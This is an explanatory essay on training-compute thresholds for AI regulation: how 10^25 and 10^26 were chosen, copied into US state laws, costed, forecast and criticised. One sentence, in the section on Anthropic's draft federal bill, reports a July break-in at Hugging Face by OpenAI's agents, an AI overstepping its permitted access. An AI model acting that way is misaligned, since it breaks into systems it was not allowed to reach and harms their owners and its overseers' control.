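A common explanation for the two thresholds is that the Americans set theirs just above the existing models and the Europeans set theirs to include GPT-4. This explanation works well if regulators took GPT-4's training compute to be about 2 × 10^25 and wanted a power of ten. A disagreement about whether to cover GPT-4 would then be enough to produce both numbers, because 10^25 is the largest power of ten that includes it and 10^26 is the smallest that excludes it.

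The evidence is stronger for the European threshold than for the American one. The Commission named the models it wanted to include, and the legal definition also suggests that it meant to cover them. The evidence that the American threshold was set just above existing models is the earlier voluntary commitments and the fact that no known model had reached 10^26, but there is no official explanation. "Just above" also understates the gap, since 10^26 is about five times the estimate for GPT-4. Heim and Koessler report that developers were increasing training compute about fourfold a year, and at that rate a fivefold increase would take around fourteen months.

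The preference for powers of ten affected which models the thresholds covered. Thresholds of 1.5 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 would also have fallen on either side of GPT-4, but they would have differed by a factor of two instead of ten. With the American threshold at 3 × 10^25, the later Llama 3.1 405B would have been covered in both the United States and the European Union.

The thresholds do not seem to come from weighing costs against benefits. The EU set its threshold ten times lower than the US did, even though its duties were heavier, requiring developers to assess and reduce risks as well as report them. Heavier duties would normally be expected to apply only to larger models.

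### What the thresholds cost in dollars

A threshold in operations is also a rough threshold in money. In March 2024 Clark, in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, worked out the price of reaching each one. Jack Clark is a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. He assumed Nvidia's H100 chips, then its latest, working at 40 percent of their peak 8-bit speed (about 8 × 10^14 operations per second) and costing $2 an hour:

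10^26 ÷ (8 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 34.7 million chip-hours, or about $69 million

He added 50% for bugs and failed runs, which brought the cost of training at the American threshold to about $104 million and at the European one to about $10.4 million.

These estimates are probably low. Meta reported about 31 million H100 hours for Llama 3.1 405B. At that rate and Clark's price, 10^26 operations would cost roughly $160 million, before allowing for failures. The figure is higher mainly because Meta used 16-bit arithmetic, which runs at half the speed. Developing a model also involves much more than its final training run. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said GPT-4 cost "much more" than $100 million, though it used perhaps a fifth of 10^26 operations.

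The dollar figures show which companies the thresholds would have affected. Very few American companies had spent $100 million on one training run, but many had spent $10 million. Clark predicted that the EU would regulate far more companies than it expected, and guessed that Mistral's newest model had already exceeded the threshold. If he was right about Mistral, the compromise covered one of the companies the French government had tried to protect.

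### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for capabilities and "an even cruder proxy" for large-scale harm, and they don't claim that a model becomes dangerous at 10^25 or 10^26 operations. They argue that regulators cannot examine every model closely and need an easy way to decide which ones to examine. In their view, a developer whose model crosses the threshold should have to notify the government, test the model and assess its risks, and the results should determine which safeguards the model needs. A regulator could require some precautions from the start, provided the developer can drop them if they prove unnecessary.

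Compute suits this purpose partly because a compute threshold is hard to evade. A developer who uses less compute to stay below it will usually end up with a weaker model, which is also likely to be less risky. Heim compares compute thresholds to rules on how far boats must keep from whales and to rules for vehicles over 3.5 tonnes, a limit that doesn't mark the exact weight at which a van becomes dangerous.

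This is a good defence of a crude measure when crossing the threshold imposes only a small burden. If the duty is to send the government a report, wrongly including a harmless model creates some unnecessary paperwork. Mistakes have more serious consequences under the AI Act, although a developer can try to rebut the presumption. A dangerous model that falls below the threshold may also never receive the closer examination on which the scheme depends.

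The argument is less useful for deciding where to set the threshold. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that the risks at different amounts of compute are very uncertain. They describe three options as of 2024: covering only models beyond the current frontier (10^26 to 10^27 operations), starting at the frontier (10^25 to 10^26), or starting below it (10^24 to 10^25). A lower threshold gives more protection against surprises but burdens more developers whose models are harmless. They place the American order in the first group and the EU in the second, but they can't say which choice was right, because that depends on how dangerous the models are.

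### The charge that the line is arbitrary

Critics soon called the thresholds arbitrary, but they meant different things. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) calls the value of 10^26 itself arbitrary. In a July 2024 paper quoted by ABC News, the computer scientist Sara Hooker found "no clear scientific support" for using compute as a proxy for risk, and predicted that the thresholds would probably fail to reduce it. The investor Ben Horowitz asked what would happen if a model that could cure cancer needed 10^26 operations. Under Biden's order, its developer would have had to report it and share test results, but could then have continued developing it.

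Hooker's objection is the most serious, though "no clear scientific support" goes too far if it means that compute is unrelated to capability. Researchers have found that models' errors in predicting text fall fairly smoothly as compute increases, but particular abilities are much harder to predict. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model. Smaller versions could barely do arithmetic, but performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 operations. Deriving a threshold from danger would have required a similar figure for, say, the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, and nobody had one in 2023.

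Supporters mostly conceded that the numbers were imprecise. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, told ABC News that compute was "sort of the best thing we have". Scott Wiener, a California state senator whose 2024 bill also used 10^26, argued that the figure excluded released models that developers had already tested for highly hazardous capabilities. If the tests were good enough, his argument supports a threshold above the tested models, but it would justify 5 × 10^25 or 10^27 just as well.

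### A small circle of authors

The white paper that offered 10^26 as an example has 24 authors, from universities, research institutes such as the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Oxford, and companies that such rules would cover, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The companies had useful knowledge of how developers plan training, but they also had an interest in the outcome, since a threshold above every existing model would impose no requirements on them at first.

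Supporters and critics of compute thresholds came from the same circle. Hooker is one of the 24 listed authors on Anderljung and colleagues' paper, although they state that being listed does not necessarily mean endorsing every claim. They thank Heim, who was then at GovAI, and Clark in their acknowledgements. When Heim and Koessler reviewed the literature in 2024, they cited only four works that proposed using training compute thresholds, and each had Heim or Anderljung as an author.

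A new field inevitably has few specialists, and close ties among them are not a sign of bad faith. But a legislator who found 10^26 in several papers could easily have overestimated how many people had reached that number independently. A minister in the 1990s who kept seeing two degrees in the work of Swart and Vellinga could have made the same mistake.

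## How the compute thresholds spread into later laws

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, ending the federal requirement to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. But California legislators had already copied the figure into a bill, and within eighteen months of the revocation three states had enacted laws containing it.

The wording is the clearest evidence of copying. Biden's order applied to models trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". California's SB 1047 (2024) and SB 53 (2025) both use this phrase, and New York's 2025 bill also mentions both kinds of operation. Integer arithmetic plays little part in training large models, and EU legislators left it out of their definition. California's drafters might have arrived at 10^26 by their own reasoning, but it is very unlikely that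 they chose the same twelve words independently.

### California's two attempts

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, a little over three months after Biden signed the order. His first version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and any others likely to perform as well as a model trained with that much compute in 2024. Start-ups feared that the rules would soon reach them, so he dropped the performance test and added a requirement that training cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing.

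Clark and the 2023 white paper had both put the cost of 10^26 operations at around $100 million, so at 2024 prices the cost and compute tests selected roughly the same models. The dollar figure was probably the compute figure converted into money.

SB 1047 would have required developers to write a safety plan before training, be able to shut the model down completely, and pay for annual outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He was objecting to the use of size as the criterion at all, so a different compute threshold would not have answered his objection.

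Newsom then requested the expert report that Bommasani and colleagues completed in June 2025. They considered training compute the most attractive of the cost-based measures, but thought it usually worked best in combination with other measures. They were sceptical of general thresholds based on the size of the developer. Their report supports the use of compute but does not endorse 10^26 or recommend any other number of operations for California.

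Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's second bill, exactly a year after the veto. It keeps the 10^26 threshold but changes most of the rest, dropping the first bill's requirements for a shutdown mechanism and an outside audit. Anyone who trains a frontier model must publish a report on it before release and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risks. Legislators followed the experts' advice to combine compute with another measure, but they chose revenue, the kind of measure the experts had doubted. A well-funded laboratory with no product to sell could train a frontier model and avoid the heavier duties.

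Wiener's earlier defence of 10^26, that it excluded models already released, also no longer held. Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, and the research group Epoch AI estimated its training compute at several times 10^26. The legislature kept the threshold anyway. Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53, accepted the figure as a starting point but warned that some powerful models might fall below it.

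Newsom had objected to size-based rules, but he signed one once the duties were lighter. A crude threshold is easier to accept when crossing it mostly means publishing documents. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that usually favours light regulation, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

### New York and Illinois

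New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Like SB 1047, it covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It also covered models trained to imitate a frontier model if the training cost more than $5 million.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after legislative leaders agreed to replace much of it with California's terms. The amended version has the $500 million revenue test but gives developers 72 hours to report serious incidents, while California generally allows 15 days. Hochul said that by building on California's law, New York was creating "a unified benchmark". She was defending the benefit of matching another state, which doesn't show that the figure was right.

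Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. Mondaq reports that the law was modeled on California's and uses the same 10^26 and $500 million figures. Illinois legislators kept those numbers even though they added to California's duties by requiring annual audits by independent third parties, which neither of the other states requires.

Matching the other states' threshold makes practical sense because all three laws apply to any developer whose models people in the state can use. If Illinois had chosen 10^25, large developers across the country would have had to follow its rules for many more models, and the state would have faced a political fight with them. If it had chosen 10^27, developers would have gained little relief, because they would still have had to comply with California's and New York's rules at 10^26.

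The companies also encourage states to copy one another's laws. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill and released a governance framework designed to fit all three state laws, according to Mondaq. It also suggested to Massachusetts lawmakers that their bill include a requirement similar to the one in Illinois, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports. Anthropic, however, supported the Massachusetts version. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, describes an emerging consensus among the state bills and international approaches, centred on published safety frameworks. That consensus concerns companies' duties and would hold even if the compute threshold changed.

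| Instrument | Date | Compute figure | Second criterion | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | 10^26 | None | Report training plans and test results | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 2024 | 10^25 | None, but the Commission can designate smaller models | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents | Duties apply since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
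| California SB 1047 | August 2024 | 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million | Safety plan, shutdown ability, audits | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Transparency and incident reports; safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025, since amended | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Similar to California, with faster incident reports | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
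| Illinois SB 315 | July 2026 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Similar to California, plus annual audits | Enacted; frameworks and audits due from January 2028 |

### New numbers around the European threshold

The European figure has changed as little as the American one, but the Commission has added other numbers alongside it. In July 2025 it published guidelines on which models count as general-purpose. As a rule of thumb, a model counts if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that can only transcribe speech does not count, even if it was trained with 10^24 FLOP.

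Unlike the legislators who chose 10^25, the Commission gave a reason for 10^23. A recital to the AI Act treats models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, as significantly general. The Commission took 10^23 as roughly the compute such a model typically needs. By the standard formula, a model with a billion parameters reaches 10^23 after

10^23 ÷ (6 × 10^9) ≈ 1.7 × 10^13 tokens

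or about 17 trillion. That is slightly more data than Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, a model about 400 times larger. In a consultation document three months earlier, the Commission had proposed 10^22, which corresponds to 1.7 trillion tokens. The billion parameters come from the Act, but the exponent depends on what counts as a large amount of data, rather as WBGU's temperature limit depended on the size of its margin.

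The guidelines also explain when a company that modifies someone else's model takes on the duties of a developer. It does so if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is

3.8 × 10^25 ÷ 3 ≈ 1.3 × 10^25

Heim and Koessler put typical fine-tuning at about 1 percent of the original training compute, or 3.8 × 10^23 operations for this model. An ordinary customer would therefore have to use more than thirty times the typical fine-tuning compute to become responsible for the model as a developer. SB 1047 had a similar rule, but with a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations and a requirement that the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million.

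A company that modifies a model often doesn't know how much compute the original took. In that case the Commission uses a third of 10^25 for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for the rest. Because this rule also relies on the 10^25 threshold, officials who change the threshold would have to adjust the rule too. The guidelines are easier to revise than the Act. They set out how the Commission interprets the law, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret it differently.

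### American officials who chose other figures

Unlike the state laws, the Treasury's rule on American investment in Chinese technology did not copy the 10^26 threshold from Biden's order. The rule, which took effect in January 2025, prohibits certain investments in companies developing AI systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the order's figure, and requires investors to notify the Treasury of others above 10^23. For systems trained mainly on biological data, the prohibition starts at 10^24, ten times the order's figure for such systems.

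The Treasury had asked for comments on 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 before choosing the general figure. It still considered only powers of ten, but it treated the value as an open question, under the same president who had signed the order. Its threshold also had a different purpose from the order's. An investment ban works only if it covers the Chinese companies the government is worried about, and they might train smaller models than the leading American companies do.

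In June 2026 President Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models. According to Mondaq, the order contains no compute figure and leaves the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models the scheme covers. The director can consider capabilities or intelligence about threats, and can include a dangerous small model that a compute threshold would miss. But a developer can't work out in advance whether the scheme will apply to its next model. This uncertainty matters less in a voluntary scheme than it would under a law with fines.

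Some members of Congress also chose not to use a compute figure. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July 2026 by Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers a system if training cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices and an operator offering it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The training cost threshold, including its basis in cloud prices, resembles the one in SB 1047. The $500 million figure matches the one in SB 53, although SB 53 counts the whole company's revenue. If Lieu and Moran took the $100 million from earlier bills, they kept the dollar equivalent of the 10^26 threshold but not the threshold itself.

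The revenue tests are therefore weak evidence that early numbers no longer influence legislators. The tests do change who has to comply, and they make the compute threshold less important in determining that. But $500 million has become a standard figure too. In July 2025 Anthropic suggested limiting transparency rules to companies with around $100 million in revenue or around $1 billion in spending on research or capital investment. After California chose $500 million, Anthropic used that figure for revenue in its June 2026 proposal and kept $1 billion for research.

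### Treaty proposals from 10^24 to 10^27

The thresholds in international proposals have varied much more. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to prevent the creation of superintelligent AI, published a draft agreement that would ban training above 10^24 operations and monitor it above 10^22. Earlier that year Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute had proposed a cap of 10^27, a thousand times higher than MIRI's, in his essay *Keep the Future Human*.

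This spread counts against a strong anchoring effect. MIRI and Aguirre certainly knew of 10^25 and 10^26, but MIRI chose a tenth of the lower figure and Aguirre chose ten times the higher one. MIRI wants to halt general AI development well below the level it has already reached, while Aguirre would have let developers go somewhat beyond the largest known models of the time. If the early figures moved either proposal closer to them, the effect was too small to distinguish from that of their different aims.

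The contrast with the state laws suggests that legislators copied 10^26 mainly to match one another. When a state uses California's number, companies can run a single compliance programme. People drafting a treaty that no country has signed have no such reason to match an existing number. Psychological anchoring should have affected the treaty drafters as well as the legislators.

The early proposals may have influenced the unit more than the value. MIRI and Aguirre both set limits on training operations and used powers of ten, much as the small island states had kept to temperature. But they could have chosen training compute for other reasons, including that developers know it in advance, so the shared unit is only modest evidence of copying.

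### The draft federal bill

In October 2026 a dispute began over whether US law should include the European figure. Politico reported on 16 October that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a draft bill on frontier AI. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would require developers to test their models, publish the findings and have independent evaluators review them. The Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage.

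The next day David Sacks, an investor who had advised President Trump on AI, asked on X whether 10^25 FLOPs was "still the frontier". He warned that the bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), but thought some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies. On 30 November he contrasted 10^25 with the roughly 10^27 operations associated with the leading models, as EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports. He argued that large companies could absorb the cost of compliance and would gain an advantage over smaller rivals.

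Sacks says the bill uses 10^25, but neither CNA nor Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) gives a compute figure. If the bill does use that number, Sacks is right that it no longer identifies the frontier, since Llama 3.1 405B reached almost four times that amount in 2024.

Whether the bill would burden start-ups depends on its other criteria. Baker Botts notes that the framework Anthropic published in June, on which the bill builds, would apply only to developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual research spending exceeds $1 billion. Very few start-ups meet either condition. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, wrote that the bill "closely matches" the framework, so it probably includes the same size test. Sacks's objection would be serious if the bill lacked that test, but with it, a threshold of 10^25 would mainly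 add older and smaller models from companies that are already large.

Many safety advocates complained instead that the bill was too weak. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) objected that evaluators would need no licence and that Commerce would face a very high bar in court. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) collected similar criticism, including Bores's. He also quoted Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who called the bill "pretty reasonable" but judged it weaker in key ways than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. Moving the compute threshold would not meet any of these objections.

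Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied to four criticisms, none of them about the compute threshold. He acknowledged that the draft's risk threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage was "pulled directly from existing standards in California law", according to thezvi in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Illinois uses the same two numbers.

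California's law uses those numbers to help define the catastrophic risks that developers must plan for and report on. Anthropic's draft would use them to limit when a court could stop a model, which is much more consequential. Mowshowitz pointed out that the July break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not come close to either number. Cimino conceded that it was probably time to re-evaluate them. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic had promised by 20 October to revise the draft.

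None of the federal proposals had become law by late November, according to Tam in *United States*. Congress could still determine whether the 10^26 threshold stays in force, because Anthropic's draft and the original FRONTIER Act would both override much of the three state laws. On 19 November Lori Trahan, one of the FRONTIER Act's two sponsors, published an outline that would instead let states keep rules more protective than the federal ones, Broadband Breakfast reported. Her party will control both houses from January following the midterms, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Under her outline, state laws based on 10^26 could remain in force beside a federal law with a different threshold or none.

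## What a fixed compute threshold selects as technology changes

David Sacks has pointed out that 10^25 operations no longer marks the frontier, which is a reason to raise the European threshold. But there is also a reason to lower it, because developers have learned to get more out of each operation, and a model trained with 10^25 operations could do far more in 2026 than in 2023.

What developers can produce with a given amount of training compute changes every year, so a fixed threshold covers models of different capability over time. The two-degree target doesn't have this problem, because two degrees of warming will harm a coral reef about as much in 2050 as it would have in 1996.

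### Following the frontier or the capability

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. To keep 10^25 in the same position relative to the largest models for three years, legislators would have had to raise it to

10^25 × 5^3 = 1.25 × 10^27

Epoch AI gives a 90 percent interval of fourfold to sixfold growth a year, which puts the adjusted threshold between 6.4 × 10^26 and 2.2 × 10^27.

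The other calculation uses the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Anson Ho of Epoch AI and his colleagues estimated in 2024 that it had been falling about threefold a year. To keep the threshold at the capability that 10^25 operations produced in 2023, legislators would have had to lower it to

10^25 ÷ 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^23

This is close to the amount of compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. Under the same calculations, the American threshold of 10^26 becomes 1.25 × 10^28 or 3.7 × 10^24.

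The two adjusted thresholds differ by a factor of 3,375. They serve different aims, so leaving the number alone is not a compromise between them. The Commission reasoned in 2023 that nobody yet understood the most advanced models well enough. On that reasoning, the threshold should rise with the frontier, and older models should drop out as people gain experience with them. A legislator who worries about a particular ability, such as helping a novice to make a biological weapon, needs a threshold that falls. A model with this ability keeps it after larger models overtake it.

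A fixed number of operations also gets cheaper. Epoch AI's dashboard shows chip performance per dollar rising by 49 percent a year since 2023. Clark put the cost of training with 10^26 operations at about $104 million in March 2024. If rental prices fell in step with chip prices, the same training run would cost about $38 million two and a half years later, so the threshold would apply to companies with much smaller budgets than its supporters had in mind.

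### How fast does the required compute fall?

The threefold figure is near the low end of the published estimates, and the table repeats the calculation for several other estimates. Its last column gives the price of that much training at Clark's 2024 rates, excluding his allowance for failed runs.

| Fall per year | Source of the rate | 10^25 after three years | Cost of training |
|---|---|---|---|
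| 1.5 times | Low end of the interval for the 2024 study | 3.0 × 10^24 | $2.1 million |
| 3 times | Central estimate of the 2024 study | 3.7 × 10^23 | $260,000 |
| 6 times | Main estimate of a 2025 study | 4.6 × 10^22 | $32,000 |
| 10 times | Ho's best guess in 2026 | 1.0 × 10^22 | $6,900 |
| 16 times | MIRI's median | 2.4 × 10^21 | $1,700 |
| 60 times | MIRI's weighted average | 4.6 × 10^19 | $32 |

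Ho collected most of these rates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 newsletter that gives his own views. His 80 percent interval for the rate runs from 2 to 50 times a year. After three years, the lowered threshold could therefore be anything from 1.25 × 10^24 down to 8 × 10^19, a range of more than 15,000 to one.

The highest rates come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), an analysis of models from 2023 to 2025. These rates can't have held for all kinds of training over three years. If they had, anyone could now match a leading model of 2023 for the price of a restaurant meal, and people would know about it. Even Ho's tenfold rate is hard to accept over long periods. He points out that it implies a millionfold gain between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which were released almost six years apart and don't look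 very different in design.

One of the two main ways to estimate the rate is to pick a level of capability, find models that reached it with less and less compute, and draw a line through them. There are usually only a few such models. In one case, GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. If that pace held for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Ho co-wrote and which supplies the sixfold rate in the table, also compares models directly. These comparisons give reductions of between 2 and 400 times a year, and the paper calls the method "quite unreliable".

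The alternative is to fit a statistical model to many AI systems, which requires assumptions about how compute, capability and time are related. Ho and his co-authors assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time. Ho accepts that this is false, and reports Parker Whitfill's argument that the true rate of growth could be up to nine times slower than the paper's estimate. Most studies also rely on test scores, which developers can raise without making a model more useful in practice.

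What the rates measure is also uncertain. In experiments that Ho describes, researchers compared the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16, so its advantage grew with the size of the training run. In an extrapolation to 10^23 operations, two innovations account for most of the gain. But no experiment went beyond 10^18, so this conclusion depends on extending the curve across five powers of ten. If it is right, part of the measured progress comes from building larger models rather than from new discoveries, and the compute needed to reproduce a 2023 model has fallen more slowly than the table implies.

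The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the figure most policymakers will see, an improvement of roughly two to six times a year, which it takes from a 2024 study and which reflects none of this. Ho's interval for his own 2024 study, recalculated with newer data, is 1.5 to 64 times a year. He thinks the evidence supports "several times" a year but not a particular number. That evidence shows that a fixed threshold covers fewer and fewer of the models with a given capability, but it is too imprecise to determine where a capability-based threshold should now be.

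### How many models are above the thresholds

Epoch AI's list of publicly known models trained with at least 10^25 operations runs to mid-2025 and has 33 entries. Epoch thought another 22 models were probably below that threshold but could not rule them out. The only entries with estimates above 10^26 are xAI's Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26, which Epoch labels speculative. Grok 4, released in July 2025 and not on the list, is estimated at about 5 × 10^26.

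Epoch rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision, and eight models have no figure. Its low-precision estimate for Mistral Large is 1.1 × 10^25, just above the European threshold, which supports Clark's guess that Mistral had already passed the threshold by early 2024.

When a developer publishes too little, Epoch often estimates a model's training compute from its test scores. When Epoch tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Claude 3 Opus, which Epoch lists at 1.6 × 10^25 using this method, could easily be above or below the threshold.

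GPT-5's compute is uncertain in the same way. Ho's comparison with Grok 4 gives about 10^26, almost exactly the American threshold. But according to a headline on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5, which is listed at 6.4 × 10^25 in the mid-2025 list. Outsiders can't tell from these figures whether GPT-5 is a frontier model under California law, though OpenAI presumably knows.

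Even less compute information is public for 2026. Most closed models released that year have no public compute estimate. In September, Epoch ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first on its capabilities index, but the largest training run Epoch knew of was still that of Grok 4, a model by then more than a year old. Regulators have little independent information either. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the European and American rules relied on developers' own figures and had no technical means of checking them.

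### Forecasts and how they have fared

Two groups published forecasts within about a month of each other in 2025. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected the total compute available for AI, estimated the share that would go into training, and divided that share among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in earlier years. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) first projected the size of the largest training run from investment, chip prices and training time, then assumed that the sizes of other models would be distributed below it in the historical pattern.

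| Forecast | Threshold | Date | Central forecast | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2026 | 10 | – |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2027 | 30 | 10 to 80 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2028 | 80 | – |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^26 | End of 2028 | 81 | 45 to 148 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^25 | End of 2028 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2030 | 235 | 61 to 528 |

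Epoch's ranges come from a pessimistic and an optimistic scenario for the industry, while Kumar and Manning's are 90 percent intervals. The forecasts agree fairly well, although Kumar and Manning expect the number of models above 10^26 to reach about 80 roughly a year later than Epoch does. Both groups used Epoch's database of notable models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be. The database also misses many smaller models, and this gap will matter more as the largest models move further above the fixed thresholds.

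The counts accelerate because there are always a few very large models and many more smaller ones. A threshold near the top catches only the largest models, but as the frontier advances, the same threshold also catches more ordinary ones. Kumar and Manning also forecast that a steady 14 to 16 models each year would come within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. The rising counts therefore come mainly from the threshold staying fixed, and much less from new developers reaching the frontier.

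These forecasts are hard to evaluate, but Epoch tested a simplified version of its method on past years. Using data up to 2022, it predicted how many new models would pass each of four high thresholds in 2024, and was off by an average of five models. With data up to 2019, the average error was 8.5 models.

Epoch forecast ten models above 10^26 by the start of 2026, but the public estimates here identify only three. The other seven may exist, with no way for anyone outside the companies to count them. The forecast may also have been somewhat high. Ho wrote in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and GPT-5 was evidently smaller than the trend suggested.

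The counts also don't show how many models the law covers. Kumar and Manning point out that a model available only in China is outside European and American rules, and that it was unclear whether the EU would treat image and video generators as general-purpose models. A company that modifies someone else's model may also have duties, which would add to the total.

### Computing longer, and learning from larger models

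Developers now use large amounts of compute to make models more capable during inference, when someone uses the model, as well as during training. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely known "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Such models generally do better on hard problems when they compute for longer. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) describes how more inference can make up for less training, and warns that a measure based on training alone can understate a model's effect on the world.

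Since reasoning models appeared, the top score on Epoch's capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Ho cites an estimate that early reasoning models improved results on some science and mathematics tests by about as much as a tenfold increase in training efficiency would have.

Epoch does not use test scores to estimate the training compute of reasoning models, because the usual relationship between scores and compute may not hold for them. Legislators who use compute to predict capability rely on the same relationship.

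A model can also learn from a larger one, a process called distillation. In an early example that Ho describes, DistilBERT kept 97 percent of the capabilities of BERT, the model it learned from, with 3 percent of the compute. The usual count leaves out the compute that went into the larger model. (The AI Act's definition goes some way to correct this by including the generation of artificial training data.)

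Both developments allow capable models to fall below a training-compute threshold. The threshold still has some use, because somebody has to train the larger model first. Ho notes that distillation lowers the cost of existing capabilities but does not by itself let developers surpass the best existing model. A compute threshold is therefore more likely to catch the first model with a dangerous ability than the later ones that match it.

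When New York's legislators adopted California's language in March 2026, they removed their provision on models trained to imitate a frontier model, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*.

### The case against compute as a proxy

Sara Hooker published her paper against compute thresholds in July 2024, two months before o1-preview came out. According to Ansari's summary in *Beyond Training* (2026), she objected that the thresholds ignore improvements made at the time of use and assume a stable relationship between training compute and capability. Reasoning models such as o1-preview soon became a much stronger example for her argument than any available when she wrote.

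Epoch's estimates suggest a limit to her criticism. Epoch can work out a model's compute from its test scores to within a factor of about two, which would be impossible if compute and capability were unrelated. But the method works only for models without extended reasoning, and Epoch calibrates it on models of similar efficiency. Compute is a reasonable guide to which of two similar models from the same year is more capable, but a poor one for comparing models from different years, as a law must do if it keeps the same threshold for several years.

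In *Beyond FLOPs*, published in the Harvard JOLT Digest in 2026, Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, two lawyers at the firm Cravath, repeat and extend the criticism. They argue that compute measures only one part of a model's development, so rules based on it will always include some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. They add that the rules may push developers towards designs that need less compute, for reasons unrelated to safety. A developer might also stop training at the threshold and release a less reliable model than it could have made.

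That last possibility seems unlikely under the American state laws, because their duties are fairly light. A company that could sell a better model would have little reason to hold back, and Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn give no example of one that has. The incentive to hold back is stronger in Europe, where the duties are heavier.

In August 2026 Michelle Lopes Maldonado of the Center for Data Innovation pointed out that a threshold legislators had set for a handful of systems would soon apply to a couple of hundred. She called the result a "compliance tax" on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk, and noted that two models with identical capabilities could face different rules. Her complaint about unequal treatment is sound, but the one about a compliance tax needs qualifying, because the state laws' revenue test exempts smaller developers from the heavier duties, and a few large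 developers may train many of the models in Epoch's forecast.

### A crude filter and a second test

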